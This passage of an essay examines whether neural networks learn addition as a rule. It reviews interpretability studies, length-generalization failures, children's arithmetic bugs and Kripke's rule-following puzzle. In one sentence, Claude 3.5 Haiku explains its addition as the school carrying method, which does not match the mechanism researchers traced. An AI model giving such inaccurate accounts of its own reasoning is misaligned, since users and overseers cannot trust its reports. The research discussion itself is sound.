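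After plain training, the probes recovered the last digit of the first number in 87.0% of cases and of the second number in 98.1%. They recovered the last digit of the sum in only 12.7%, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. Auxiliary training raised this to 84.8%, but exact-match accuracy was only 26.65% one or two digits past the training range and 0.10% beyond that. The researchers infer that better access to numerical information inside a model is not enough for it to add longer numbers reliably.

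That conclusion is sound, but the probe is weak evidence that the model lacks a procedure. It used numbers of at most three digits, while the failures occurred at 16 digits or more, so it does not show whether the last digit was readable in the sums that failed. The last digit is also the only one that never depends on a carry. After auxiliary training, the last two digits together were readable in only 9.6% of cases, compared with 1% by guessing. A low probe score also does not mean that a model lacks the information, since the plain model got 94.44% of sums within its training range right, including the last digit.

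### A bag of heuristics

To support their diagnosis, Barman and colleagues cite research into how language models add. In each layer of a transformer, attention copies information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at each token. The block's units are called neurons. Researchers can test what a neuron contributes by switching it off or replacing its activity with activity from a different problem.

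Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four language models not specially trained in arithmetic. Their main example is the subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 in Llama3-8B. This model reads each whole number up to 1000 as one token, so it does not receive the digits separately. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. From about the 16th layer on, neurons at that position raise the scores of possible answers. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as the first number being even. Each neuron adds only slightly to the score of 158, but together they raise it above the score of every other answer.

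Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because the patterns work independently and in no particular order. A heuristic here is a partial pattern that gives right answers on some inputs without carrying out the general procedure. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other problems.

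The model's mistakes are also what one would expect of a vote among weak patterns. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the problems it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers saved copies at many stages of training, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage when the model was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

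All the numbers in this study fitted into one token, so its results do not directly cover 20-digit sums, but they suggest where such sums would go wrong. A neuron that makes results between 150 and 180 more likely can help with one group of digits in a long answer. A model that writes long numbers in groups of three digits could apply all its heuristics to each group, but it would also have to match the groups correctly and handle carries between them, which none of the heuristics does. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that process single digits might work differently, and that they sorted neurons into patterns that people find easy to recognize.

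### Numbers as waves

Many of these patterns repeat at regular intervals: even numbers, for instance, or numbers that end in 8. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, describe them mathematically as waves. They trained GPT-2-XL, an already trained language model of 1.5 billion weights, on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of held-out sums right. In simplified form, the score that it gives to a candidate answer n, when the true sum is s, is

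score(n) = Σ w_T · cos(2π(n − s) / T)

Each term is a wave with period T and weight w_T that peaks at the true sum and at every T steps from it. For 15 + 93 = 108, the wave with period 2 peaks at all even numbers, the wave with period 5 peaks at 103, 108 and 113, and the wave with period 10 peaks at 98, 108 and 118. A long wave, with period 520, is high for numbers near 108. It does not have to peak at exactly 108, because the short waves pick out the right number within that region.

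Selectively removing the waves had the effects this account predicts. Accuracy fell to 35.9% without the long waves in the feed-forward blocks, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Accuracy fell to 78.4% without the short waves in the attention outputs, and the errors were smaller than 6.

The short waves came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums from random initial weights, it developed no such waves and was often off by one, though it still got 94.44% of held-out sums right. This network fits the pattern-matching view well, since it had learned to estimate sums closely enough to usually be correct.

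In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced similar waves to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model what time it would be four hours after 18:00. In one layer, 28 neurons compute the sum 18 + 4 = 22. These neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's combined output points in a direction on a circle that represents the remainder when 22 is divided by the group's period, such as 0 for period 2 and 2 for period 5. Switching off these 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

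The model uses the same neurons for questions about months and weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted part of the model's internal state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. So this mechanism is more general than a collection of patterns for strings like "6+8=". The transplant also made 114 more likely, sometimes more likely than 14. The researchers suggest this may be because the model never needs the hundreds place for months. Remainders for periods up to 100 determine a sum only up to a multiple of 100, so they cannot distinguish 14 from 114.

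For small numbers, remainders and an estimate are enough to give an exact answer. If the remainder on division by 100 is right and the estimate is off by less than 50, only one number fits both. But the error has to stay below 50 however large the numbers are. An estimate with an error of 1% is off by about 1 when the sum is 108, and by 5,000 when the sum is 500,000. If the mechanism handles each number as a whole, it should therefore get the last two digits of long sums right and the digits above them wrong. This prediction may not apply to models that split long numbers into several tokens, but those models have to handle carries between the groups of digits.

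Zhou and colleagues found that all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on their sums were multiples of 10. They took this as a hint that these models also use waves. The evidence is weak, because a model that adds in columns and misses the carry from the units to the tens is also off by exactly 10.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic traced addition in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a similar division of labour. For 36 + 59, one pathway uses only the last digits. An internal feature in this pathway responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Another pathway uses approximate sizes, and in it a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. Together the pathways give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

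The researchers checked this by suppressing parts of the mechanism. Without the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model gave 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. The pattern was not perfectly regular. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1 from the units to the tens, which did not match the mechanism the researchers had traced.

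The feature for 6 and 9 is a small lookup table that the model also uses outside written sums. For example, it helped the model predict 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. A table for last digits works for numbers of any length, but the features for rough sizes do not, because "something near 36" covers only a few numbers and each further digit multiplies the number of such regions by ten. The tests covered numbers below 100, so they do not show how the model fails on long sums.

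### Carry circuits in small networks

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) contrast Claude's mixed strategy with the exact procedures they found in much smaller networks, which read one digit at a time and were trained only on arithmetic. These networks are the main evidence that a transformer can do more than match patterns.

Their work builds on *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, which examined a one-layer network for five-digit sums. For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads collect information from three neighbouring columns. One head supplies the last digit of the column's own sum, which has ten possible values. Another supplies whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to 9 or does neither. The third supplies whether the column beyond that produces a carry. The researchers propose that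 the feed-forward block stores the correct digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they did not confirm this by experiment.

The proposed table amounts to the limited-carry addition of the previous section, with a window of three columns. A network using this table should fail when a carry has to travel too far, and the actual network did badly on sums such as 445 + 555.

However, Quirke and colleagues report that the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001, which is what a two-column window would produce. The units give 1 and a carry, so the tens digit becomes 0. Without that carry, the tens add up to only 9, so a two-column window misses the carry into the hundreds, and the network writes 9 there and 0 in front. One answer does not establish which function the network computes, but this one fits a definite deviant rule, which the pattern-matching view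 gives no reason to expect.

Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and added many sums with long carry chains to the training data. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. The method the researchers reconstructed from them gives every column one of three labels: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly does not, and U, for uncertain, if its digits add to 9. To combine neighbouring columns, it keeps the left column's label unless that is U, and then it uses the right column's label. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both U, and the units are 1. U and U give U, and U and 1 give 1, so a carry reaches the thousands and the answer starts with 1. The method is exact, and it lets the network write the leading digit first.

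The researchers searched the networks' components and found the parts of this method in all 27 accurate networks that could add. To test whether these parts were sufficient, they took a five-digit network, kept 48 of its 152 active components and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48. A more disruptive replacement left 62%, so the account of this network is good but incomplete. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also finds a separate step for carries. In its two-layer networks, the second layer sorts sums by whether a carried 1 is due. The paper compares these networks to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry.

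These results refute the claim that transformers can only match patterns when they add, though they do not show that the networks have a rule that works at any length. Quirke and colleagues trained their networks for particular lengths, and the components that handle carries sit at particular places in the string. Training on 15-digit numbers does not reward a network for developing a component for the sixteenth column. The network could carry out an exact procedure on every sum it was trained for and still fail at 16 digits, so a collapse beyond the training range is poor evidence that it uses heuristics within that range.

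### What held-out sums require

A network that correctly answers sums that weren't in its training data can't simply have memorized whole sums, but it may have memorized the steps for each column, as Shintani's lookup program showed. Memorized steps could also explain the success of the network that Lee and colleagues trained to write its answers backwards, which needed to train on only about 2,500 of the million pairs of numbers below 1000.

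Suppose a network keeps a separate table for each column of a three-digit sum. The units table needs 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, because that column never receives a carry. The tens and hundreds tables need 200 each, because those columns may or may not receive one. In 2,500 random sums, each of these 500 entries occurs about 11 to 25 times on average. A network that had learned only these tables would get nearly every held-out sum right.

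Two very different networks could therefore succeed on held-out sums. One has separate tables for the units, tens and hundreds, so it has none for the thousands. The other uses one table for every column, so it could add numbers of any length if it kept the digits lined up. Both give the same answers on all three-digit sums, so distinguishing them requires testing longer sums or examining the components that do the addition.

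Separate tables are more than loose associations, since each is complete and correct for its column. But they contain no recursion, so they fit the pattern-matching view in the respect that matters most to Barman and colleagues. The boundary between this view and its rivals is therefore less sharp than it appears. Xu and colleagues' network, which ignores the thousands digits, could be described either as a set of separate tables that stops at the hundreds or as computing truncated addition.

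### Whether many heuristics can amount to a rule

Heuristics can together form a correct method on a limited range. Remainders and a close enough estimate determine a sum exactly, and a person could use them as a deliberate procedure. It would be arbitrary to deny that this is a rule just because different neurons handle different parts of it. Memorized components do not disqualify it either, since the school method also depends on a memorized table of the 200 cases of the column step.

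The school method also has a way to reuse the same table. As far as the experiments show, the mechanisms in GPT-2-XL, Llama and Claude differ in this respect. Their tables for last digits would work for numbers of any length, but their estimates would have to become more precise as the numbers grew. By this criterion, the researchers who describe these mechanisms as heuristics are right that the models lack a general procedure in the sums they studied.

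The further claim that a failing network has no rule at all needs evidence about its wrong answers. Heuristics fixed in training still produce a definite answer to every long sum, and those answers might or might not follow a short formula. Truncated addition is such a formula for Xu and colleagues' small networks. Nobody has found one for the language models that Barman and colleagues trained, but that is much weaker evidence that none exists than a failed search would be.

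Wei built a network that applies the same small rule at every position, taking account only of that position's immediate neighbours, and repeats the rule until nothing changes. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Its architecture allowed only a single rule for all columns, so it could not learn one table for the units and another for the thousands. A standard transformer has no such restriction, and training on short sums does not favour the single rule.

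## The view that the network can add but loses track of digits

Adding two long numbers takes more than the column step. A network must also find the two digits that belong to each column, keep its place, and stop after the last digit. On this view, a network that fails on long sums has learned the column step but makes mistakes in these other tasks, like a person who knows how to add but copies the numbers into the wrong columns.

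The view explains well why Shintani's network fails on two-digit sums with an extra leading zero. The zero changes the positions of the digits but none of the carries.

### Finding the matching digits

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) observed that standard transformers struggle with multi-digit addition even after training on millions of examples written with the units digit first, and that people begin a long addition by lining up the digits in columns. They hypothesized that transformers have difficulty representing a digit's place within its number, and that this "presents more of a hurdle than the actual addition itself". Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, similarly blame a naive reliance on position, which works for short numbers but fails for longer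 ones.

According to *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), a transformer that computes each digit of the answer separately has to find the matching pair of digits and every other digit that affects the incoming carry. In the paper's experiments, networks with absolute encodings did well on five-digit numbers and much worse on six-digit ones.

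Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, trained small transformers mostly on six-digit numbers, and accuracy dropped almost to zero on longer numbers. To find the fault, they examined the attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each token when it writes a digit. The network attended to the right digits in numbers up to the training length, but this pattern broke down in longer ones.

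The same collapse occurred when the task was only to add 1 to a number. For nine numbers out of ten, this changes only the last digit, so the network mainly has to copy. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested copying without any arithmetic. They trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. The networks did this well, but their accuracy fell at other delays, even though the strings were no longer than in training and contained no unfamiliar positions. The size of the drop depended strongly on the position encoding.

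Finding the right tokens is therefore a separate ability, which can fail even when there is little or nothing to calculate. But this does not show that the column step is intact in a network that fails to add. A network that uses the wrong digits will give a wrong answer whether or not it could have added the right ones.

### Knowing when to stop

A network that writes its own answer must also produce a token that marks the end. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated the decision to stop from the ability to produce the right content. In one task, SCAN, a network translates commands such as "walk left twice" into a series of actions. Transformers trained on series of up to 36 actions scored 0% on longer ones. When the researchers blocked the end token and cut off the output at the correct length, the same networks scored 100%, which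 shows that they could already produce the right actions.

Blocking the end token helped less when the training series were shorter. With a limit of 22 actions, the score rose from 0% to 53%, so the networks also got many of the actions wrong. About 80% of the test commands in that case had a form that never occurred in training.

Training a network to predict where its output ends can also make the rest of the output less accurate. In another task, recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, had to close brackets in strings ten times longer than those in training. On one version, the networks scored 98% when trained without an end token and 68% when trained with one. Newman and colleagues suggest that a network that must predict the end tracks its distance from the start of the string, and that this tracking becomes unreliable past the length of the longest training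 string.

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trace the problem in transformers mainly to absolute position encodings. They repeated the SCAN experiment with networks that had to predict where to stop. Accuracy never exceeded 36% with absolute encodings, but it was at least 94% with relative encodings whenever the training data included series of 27 actions or more.

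Neither study tested early stopping in addition, and it can explain only some of the failures. It could not have turned 4,054 into 1,054 in Xu and colleagues' padded format, because all the answers there have the same number of digits. It is a real possibility in ordinary text. Lucie-7B trained on sums of numbers with up to 30 digits, so none of the answers had more than 31. If it added perfectly but always stopped after 31 digits, it would still get roughly 40% of sums of two 31-digit numbers right, because those sums have 31-digit answers. If 31-digit and 32-digit numbers were equally common in the near band, it would score about 20% there if both numbers in a sum always had the same length, and about 10% if their lengths varied independently. It would score zero in the far band.

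Lucie-7B's actual scores, 13.60% and 2.29%, are not far from this. The same reasoning applies to the other models that Barman and colleagues tested, but in the near band Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.10% and Qwen3-0.6B scored zero. Stopping at the longest answer length in training cannot be the whole explanation for those two.

### Competence and performance

The claim that a failing network can add relies on a distinction between knowing a rule and carrying it out. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms competence and performance for this distinction in the 1960s. Competence is what a speaker knows of her language, while performance is what she actually says and understands, which also depends on memory and attention. For example, a speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar of her language.

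The same distinction applies to people's arithmetic. A person who makes occasional slips gets long sums wrong more often than short ones, but nobody would conclude that she follows a different rule for long numbers. Her mistakes fall in different places each time, and she can usually find and correct them when she checks her work.

Without some restriction, however, the distinction could excuse any failure. Even a quadder could claim to be an adder who performs badly once a number reaches 57. A defender of the view therefore has to identify the obstacle and show that removing it restores the right answers. Kripke objected that anyone who sorts a person's answers into real ones and mistakes has already assumed which rule she follows, but researchers can still test what happens when they remove a particular obstacle. The SCAN networks that scored 100% once the stopping point was set for them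 are an example.

### Independent slips

If a network's errors are like a careful person's slips, they should follow a simple formula. Suppose that it gets each column right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

share of n-digit sums that are completely right = pⁿ

If all lengths from 1 to 30 were equally common, Lucie-7B's score within its training range implies that p is about 0.9991. That value gives the earlier prediction of about 97% for 32-digit sums.

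If its slips were independent, the model would have to get about 6% of columns wrong to score only 13.60%, nearly 70 times its error rate on shorter sums. This rules out independent slips at a constant rate, the kind of error people make when they add correctly but carelessly.

It does not rule out a single mistake that spoils the whole answer. Suppose that the model misaligns the numbers in a share q of the sums, gets all of those wrong, and adds as reliably as before in the rest. Then

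share of n-digit sums that are completely right = (1 − q) × pⁿ

A score of 13.60% would mean that q is about 86%. Within the training range, q can be at most 1.4%, since the model got only 1.4% of those sums wrong. Misalignment would have to go from rare to usual within two digits. That is possible, because neither number in the training sums had a 31st column, so the model had no practice finding the digits there.

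But the formula fits any cause that makes whole answers wrong, including a set of heuristics that stops working. The wrong answers would be better evidence, because a network that adds correctly but misaligns the digits would give the correct sum of the misaligned numbers.

### Correct sums of the wrong columns

Large commercial models give such answers. A random answer has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing Bie and colleagues' six-digit test for shifted operands, but more than 8,600 wrong answers passed it. The models had apparently added and carried correctly through at least six columns of the wrong problem.

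Bie and colleagues also measured how many digits one would have to change, insert or delete to correct each wrong answer. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two groups, one that needed only a few corrections and mostly contained a wrong carry, and another that needed many and was mostly misaligned. One would expect the second group if a single mistake can spoil the whole answer.

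The carrying errors are harder to explain on this view, which assumes that the models know how to carry. About 9,900 wrong answers fitted Bie and colleagues' description of a borderline carrying error, which occurs at a column total of 9 or 10. In sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, the first error fell about where it would if each of those columns had the same chance of error, especially for Gemma 3 27B. This is evidence that the errors resemble independent slips, though several other models were less likely to go wrong at the last of the 15.

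A defender might reply that the models can carry but fail to find the digits that determine the carry. This could be true of some of the errors. A column can total 10 because its digits add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the right, so the model has to take account of other columns. It can also total 10 because its own digits add up to 10, as 6 and 4 do. That column produces a carry whatever is to its right, so a model that omits the carry has made a mistake in the carrying step itself. In random long sums the two cases are about equally common, and Bie and colleagues counted them together.

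*The Shape of Addition* (2026) also attributes most errors to carrying. When language models added three numbers, a probe could usually read a column's correct total, without the incoming carry, from the model's internal state. The paper concludes that most errors came from combining this total with the wrong carry, and a minority from adding the column itself incorrectly. The models therefore seem to add the digits of a column more reliably than they carry. Bie and colleagues do not credit the models with competence in either sense, and conclude that the models have found no reliable way to add.

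### Children's faulty procedures

Teachers face a similar problem with pupils who get some sums right and others wrong. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argues that children learn arithmetic mainly by working out procedures from examples, rather than by understanding the teacher's explanation. This makes the comparison with networks closer than it may seem.

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) distinguishes slips, in which a pupil does something unintended, from bugs, which are faulty versions of the correct procedure. A bug must predict which problems a pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn accepted a bug only if it reproduced the answers to an entire test, and truncated addition is a bug by this standard.

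Many of the errors children make are of this kind. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* analyses more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds. Simple changes to a model of the correct method, such as leaving out one rule, accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts.

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil who correctly gave 50 for 41 + 9 but gave 1345 instead of 1245 for 328 + 917. He correctly carried a 1 from the units to the tens, but then added the same 1 again in the hundreds. A child who counts carries on his fingers could make this mistake by forgetting to put the finger down after adding the carry.

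Another pupil gave 3191 for 2975 + 1828, but the correct sum is 4803. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry and left out the other digit. His teacher thought for much of the school year that his answers were random, and so did the researchers until they found the bug. So if an observer sees no pattern in wrong answers, that is weak evidence that there is none.

Some bugs are misalignments. A pupil who lines numbers up on the left works out 185 − 13 by taking 13 from 18 and bringing down the 5, which gives 55. A pupil with only this fault gets every problem right when both numbers have the same length. With 185 − 75, however, the pupil has to take 7 from 1 in the leftmost column. Brown and colleagues suggest that the pupil may then start to borrow in the wrong direction, or always take the smaller digit from the larger. A fault in alignment can therefore cause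 errors that look like a failure to understand borrowing.

A bug can also stay hidden until the numbers get longer. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* gives the example of a pupil who has practised only two-digit subtraction and may learn to borrow from the leftmost column. In 62 − 27 this gives the correct answer, 35, because the leftmost column is also the next one. In 562 − 127 she borrows from the hundreds and gets 345 instead of 435. If she notices that the leftmost column is no longer the next one, she may start borrowing from the next column, or she may still add ten to the units but no longer subtract 1 from any column.

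Brown and VanLehn call such a point an impasse and the pupil's way past it a repair. The pupil makes a repair deliberately, so it is not a slip, but she was not following it as a rule all along, since her earlier procedure did not cover the new case. A network cannot invent a repair in this way, because its weights stay the same during a test. But its behaviour in a column that never occurred in training has a similar status, because training determined that behaviour without ever rewarding or correcting it.

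Pupils with bugs in their procedures follow different rules, if we judge by their answers. A pupil who subtracts with the numbers lined up on the left, for example, computes a different function from subtraction. The same procedure can be described by its parts as ordinary subtraction with one faulty component. The two descriptions are compatible, so a network could compute a quus-like function because it applies a correct column step to the wrong digits. The description by parts is more useful to a teacher, because it shows that such a pupil does not need another lesson on borrowing.

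### What the view predicts

If a failing network has learned the column step, showing it which digits belong together should restore its correct answers without teaching it anything new about carrying. Researchers can show this in the text by putting the same letter before digits in the same column. The sum 576 + 361 = 937, written units first, then becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. They can also supply the information through the position encoding or by steering the network's attention.

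The prediction would fail for a network with a separate table for each column, because it would have no table for the extra digits even after someone pointed them out.

Most experiments with aligned digits test something slightly different, because the researchers train the network with the help. Duan and colleagues, for example, reached 100% accuracy on numbers of up to 60 digits by training a network with its attention restricted to certain positions. This shows that short sums contain enough information to teach carrying once the network can find the digits, but not that the original network, trained without help, had already learned to carry. To show that, researchers would have to correct the failing network's access to the digits without changing its weights, much as Newman and colleagues blocked the end token in networks that were already trained.

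## The view that no test result can show which rule is followed

On the most sceptical view of length failures, no number of test results could show that a network follows the rule for addition. Restoring a failing network's correct answers without changing its weights would show only that it adds under one condition and not under another. Kripke's sceptic makes the corresponding claim about people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he denies that any fact about a person makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". On his view, a test cannot settle the question because there is nothing for it to uncover, not because the evidence is weak.

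An obvious candidate for such a fact is a disposition, or what a person would do if asked. On the simplest dispositional theory, a person means addition by "+" if she would answer every question of the form x + y with the sum. She means quaddition if she would answer with the quum, Kripke's word for the result of quadding. The theory easily handles the original example, since someone who would answer 125 to 68 + 57 is not a quadder, even if nobody has asked her yet. Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and determine what she will do but not what she ought to do.

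### Numbers too long to add

Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she had taken them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Kripke therefore redefined quaddition to depart from addition only for such numbers. The new function goes by the name of skaddition:

x * y = x + y, if x and y are small enough for her to have any disposition to add them

x * y = 5, otherwise

Although one question is enough to tell an adder from a quadder in the original sense, no question can tell an adder from a skadder, because the two functions differ only where the person being questioned would give no answer.

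A network's limit is easy to calculate. A transformer has room for a fixed number of tokens, and it stores positions and other values with limited precision. If every character is one token, two n-digit numbers, an answer of n + 1 digits and the plus and equals signs take up 3n + 3 tokens. A network with room for a million tokens can therefore hold a sum of two 333,332-digit numbers and nothing longer. If engineers repaired a failing network until it added perfectly up to 100 digits, or even up to this limit, its answers would still fit both addition and a function that matches addition up to the limit and equals 5 beyond it. The same problem would arise at a higher limit if the network had room for more tokens.

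This limit is different from the lengths at which networks have failed in experiments. A network trained on 20-digit numbers usually gives an answer to a 21-digit sum, but the wrong one. Kripke's objection concerns sums for which the network gives no answer, so it applies even to a network that has never failed a test.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Similarly, a person might be disposed to give the sums of numbers she will not live long enough to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian answered that the cases differ because the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with its present physical structure, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the numbers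 in question. With such a brain she might also beat the world chess champion, but that does not mean she has the potential to do so now.

Kripke thought that nobody could know what a person with an enlarged brain would do. She might go insane, or even start to follow a quus-like rule. Engineers can run a version of this experiment on a network, and the outcome depends on how they do it. In many transformers with absolute position encodings, training produces a separate list of numbers for each place in the sequence. Engineers who add places must choose the numbers for the new lists, and until they do, nothing determines what the network would do with longer sums. With relative encodings, the existing weights may already determine an answer, but it need not be the sum. In Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, the best accuracy with such encodings was high at fifteen digits but low at twenty.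 For networks, then, Kripke was right to doubt that we can infer what a system would do with large numbers from what it does with small ones.

### Mistakes and standards

A person's dispositions can include a disposition to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If dispositions settle meaning, Smith means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. The more natural description is that Smith means addition and gets the sum wrong, but a dispositional theorist cannot say this without first deciding what Smith means.

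Xu and colleagues' network, which gives 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705, raises the same problem. Either it is an adder that makes a mistake, or it computes truncated addition correctly, and all the answers the researchers checked fit both descriptions. Breaking the procedure into parts does not settle which description is right, because a part is faulty only when judged by the school method.

Kripke regarded the objection about what a person ought to do as the most basic of the three. What she means by a word determines how she should answer if she is to keep to that meaning, whereas her dispositions determine only how she will answer. Kripke calls the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive". Philosophers disagree about whether meanings create obligations, but *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) states the requirement in a modest form that does not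 depend on whether they do. It requires that one should be able to read off, from whatever gives a word its meaning, which uses of the word are correct.

Training did not give Xu and colleagues' network a standard of this kind. It adjusted the weights whenever the output differed from the target, but every target was the correct answer for both addition and truncated addition. Neither the examples nor the weights contain the researchers' intention to teach addition.

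### Machines that embody a function

In his book, Kripke rejected the idea that a machine could supply the missing standard by embodying the addition function, and he returned to the idea in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument from a transcript of one of them. Every physical machine occasionally malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so its actual outputs never match an infinite function. Nor is it enough to say that the machine embodies the function whose values it would give if it never malfunctioned, because what counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is supposed to run.

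Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which equals multiplication for numbers below some enormous limit and gives zero otherwise. A zero beyond the limit is a malfunction if the machine runs a program for multiplication, but correct if it runs one for nultiplication. In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) makes the same point about a machine with a stuck gear. An eccentric program could require the gear to stick, so a gear that turned freely would be faulty.

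People rarely notice this problem because calculators have designers, whose intentions settle which program a calculator should run. A machine that fell from the sky would have no such standard. A trained network lies between the two. Engineers specify how the chip should multiply the weights, so a stray change in its memory is a malfunction by their standard, but nobody wrote the adding procedure. When Xu and colleagues' network gives 1,054, every part works as specified, and the answer is a fault only relative to what the researchers wanted.

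Feser argues that appealing to natural selection cannot show which program the human brain runs, because any program that selection might have given us has an alternative with equal survival value. Training provides an unusually clear example of such a tie, since addition and truncated addition earn exactly the same score on every sum of numbers below 1000. A difference in score therefore cannot explain why the network learned one and not the other.

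Some readers of Feser's post objected that anyone who understands a computer can inspect it and work out what it will do. They are right about its outputs, and in principle someone could also predict a network's outputs from its weights. But inspection would show only that the network gives 1,054, not whether it should. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* offers a different defense of machines, arguing that the usual definition of physical computation can meet Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. If so, a system could compute addition, rather than a function that differs from it only for numbers the system can't reach, even if no designer intended it to. That would answer the objection about finite machines, but it would not make truncated addition an error.

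Kripke's lecture also dealt with finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory, which can add but cannot multiply. An automaton that receives two numbers one column at a time, units first, has to store only the carry, so the length of the numbers does not matter. To multiply 1000 by 1000, it would have to write a 1 three places to the left of the 1s it had read. With long enough numbers, it would have to count more places than its memory can record. A procedure that covers every sum can therefore run on a finite memory. An ordinary transformer cannot take advantage of this, because it has to hold both numbers and the answer at once.

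### A real quadder and Kripke's problem

In Kripke's example, a person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. The sceptic grants this and every other fact about her behaviour and her mind, but argues that none of them makes it true that she meant addition. A network that gets every 21-digit sum wrong differs from an adder in a way anyone can observe. It may be a real quadder, in the sense that a quus-like function describes all its answers, without being a case of Kripke's problem.

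A network that added perfectly up to its limit would be more like Kripke's person. The sceptic could still ask whether it was following the rule for addition or for a function that differs from addition beyond that limit, and no further test could settle the question. Repairing a length failure would make a quadder appear to add, but it would not solve the sceptical problem.

In a footnote quoted in Reinikainen's *Kripke against Kripkenstein* (2024), Kripke considered a person who actually answers like a quadder. This person adds normally when the numbers are small, gives quus-like answers when they are larger, and insists that he is going on as before. Kripke wrote that we would not accept his claim, because what we call the right answer determines what we call going on in the same way.

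This remark points towards the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, in which no hidden fact makes it true that a person means addition. Other people may still say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases. Her wrong answers should not often be bizarre, and should "seem to agree with ours in procedure". Test results matter a lot by this criterion. If we extend it to networks, a missed carry in a long sum counts against a network much less than an answer of 5 would. Truncated addition is harder to classify, because the network gets all the simple cases right and its wrong answers come from a recognizable part of the school procedure.

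A defender of the comparison with Kripke may reply that length failures at least show that a finite record of use can be continued in more than one way. Jelassi and colleagues' networks, for example, continued the same kind of short sums differently depending on their position encodings. The sceptic's point is harder to dismiss as a trick of logic when some real learners do continue addition in a quus-like way.

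Past use was the easiest basis for meaning for the sceptic to reject, and Boghossian calls it indisputable that past use fails to fix meaning. Whether dispositions can fix it is a harder question, and the networks give Kripke's opponents some support here. They show that learners with the same record of correct answers can still differ in what they would do next. A dispositional theory needs there to be facts about what a learner would do, but the sceptic never denied that such facts exist and can still ask why they should determine which answers are correct.

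### Warren's dispositional answer

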